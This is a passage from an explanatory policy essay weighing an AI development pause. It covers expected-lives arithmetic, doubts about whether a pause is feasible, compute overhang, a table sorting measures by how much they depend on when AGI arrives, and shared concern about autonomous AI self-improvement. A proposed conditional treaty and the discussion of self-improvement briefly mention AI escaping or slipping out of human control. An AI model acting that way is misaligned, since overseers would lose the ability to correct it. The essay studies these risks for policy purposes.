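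A pause could also lose many lives by delaying a superintelligence that would have gone well. Irving expects that such a superintelligence would solve ageing. About 62 million people die each year, so in the extreme case where it immediately ended all deaths, a year's delay would lose 62 million lives. Irving gives superintelligence only even odds of going well, so the expected loss is 31 million. A one-year pause would save more lives than that if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points (31 million ÷ 8.2 billion). For someone who put the risk at 1%, the expected loss would be about 61 million lives, and the pause would have to remove about three-quarters of the risk to make up for it. Counting future generations would make a pause easier to justify, but these figures show why people who agree about what a pause would do can disagree about whether to have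 one.

Irving is less worried about the economy. He thinks people have barely begun to use the models they have, and could keep finding better uses for them for ten years without any new models. He admits that stronger models would do more.

Others doubt that a pause could happen, or that it could end. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* says that competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes a simple pause hard to imagine. Irving replies that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could agree to slow down, but each would still have to trust the others to comply. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would lead to a long slump. wolajacy also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace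 (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, instead thinks people are unlikely to abandon a valuable technology for very long, and calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of doing too little. There is some historical support for wolajacy's view. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, though high costs were partly responsible and other countries kept building.

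A badly designed pause could also make AGI arrive more suddenly. If companies stopped training larger models for two years but their computing power kept growing fourfold a year, they could resume with 16 times as much. A pause that also covered chips would avoid this but would be harder to negotiate.

### Sorting measures by how much they depend on dates

A government doesn't have to settle these disputes before it acts, because many measures depend little on when AGI arrives.

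| Group | Measures | Why they belong there |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Staff who can test models, measurement of research automation, software repairs, disease surveillance, practice at working without AI | They also help with ordinary attacks, outbreaks and breakdowns |
| Prepare now, use only if necessary | Draft emergency laws, equipment to shut down data centres, a list of people to pay, a conditional treaty, a plan for a pause of several months | Preparing costs far less than using them |
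| Justified only on short forecasts | An immediate pause, strict safety requirements for all new models, large payments to replace wages | The full cost starts now, even if AGI is decades away |

The first group has grown as companies have come to rely on AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than people can guard against the risks. Protecting a power grid from a faulty AI system would be worthwhile even if models never improved again. But these measures compete for the same experts, and some would take too long if AGI came in 2027, so Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with those that can be ready soonest.

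The second group follows the advice that Ford's officials missed, which was to separate making a vaccine from using it. An article in TIME proposes a conditional treaty that would commit countries now to stop dangerous training if AI came close to escaping human control. The article quotes Yann LeCun comparing such fears to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". His objection is stronger against an immediate pause than against a treaty that restricts nothing until the danger is close. The treaty's main drawbacks are the work of negotiating it and the risk that countries would disagree about whether the condition had been met.

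A government that waits for job losses before helping workers is also relying on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues note that unemployment insurance and retraining programmes can take years to set up, so even a government that expects AGI to arrive late has a reason to begin the administrative work.

### Where the camps agree

Irving's first recommendation to governments is to build defences against biological and cyber attacks, which any country can do alone. This overlaps heavily with the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues want. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, for early warning of recursive self-improvement. A government could fund both the defences and the tests without deciding who is right about superintelligence.

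The camps also share a concern about AI research that runs without people. Narayanan thinks regulators should focus more on this than on how much computing power a model uses. He quotes OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control of AI.

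They could therefore support a rule that people must understand and approve the important steps in developing a new model. The rule would be a small burden on companies if Narayanan is right that research will continue to need people. Otherwise, it would slow companies down, but only once AI could do the research without people, which is when all three see a danger of losing control.
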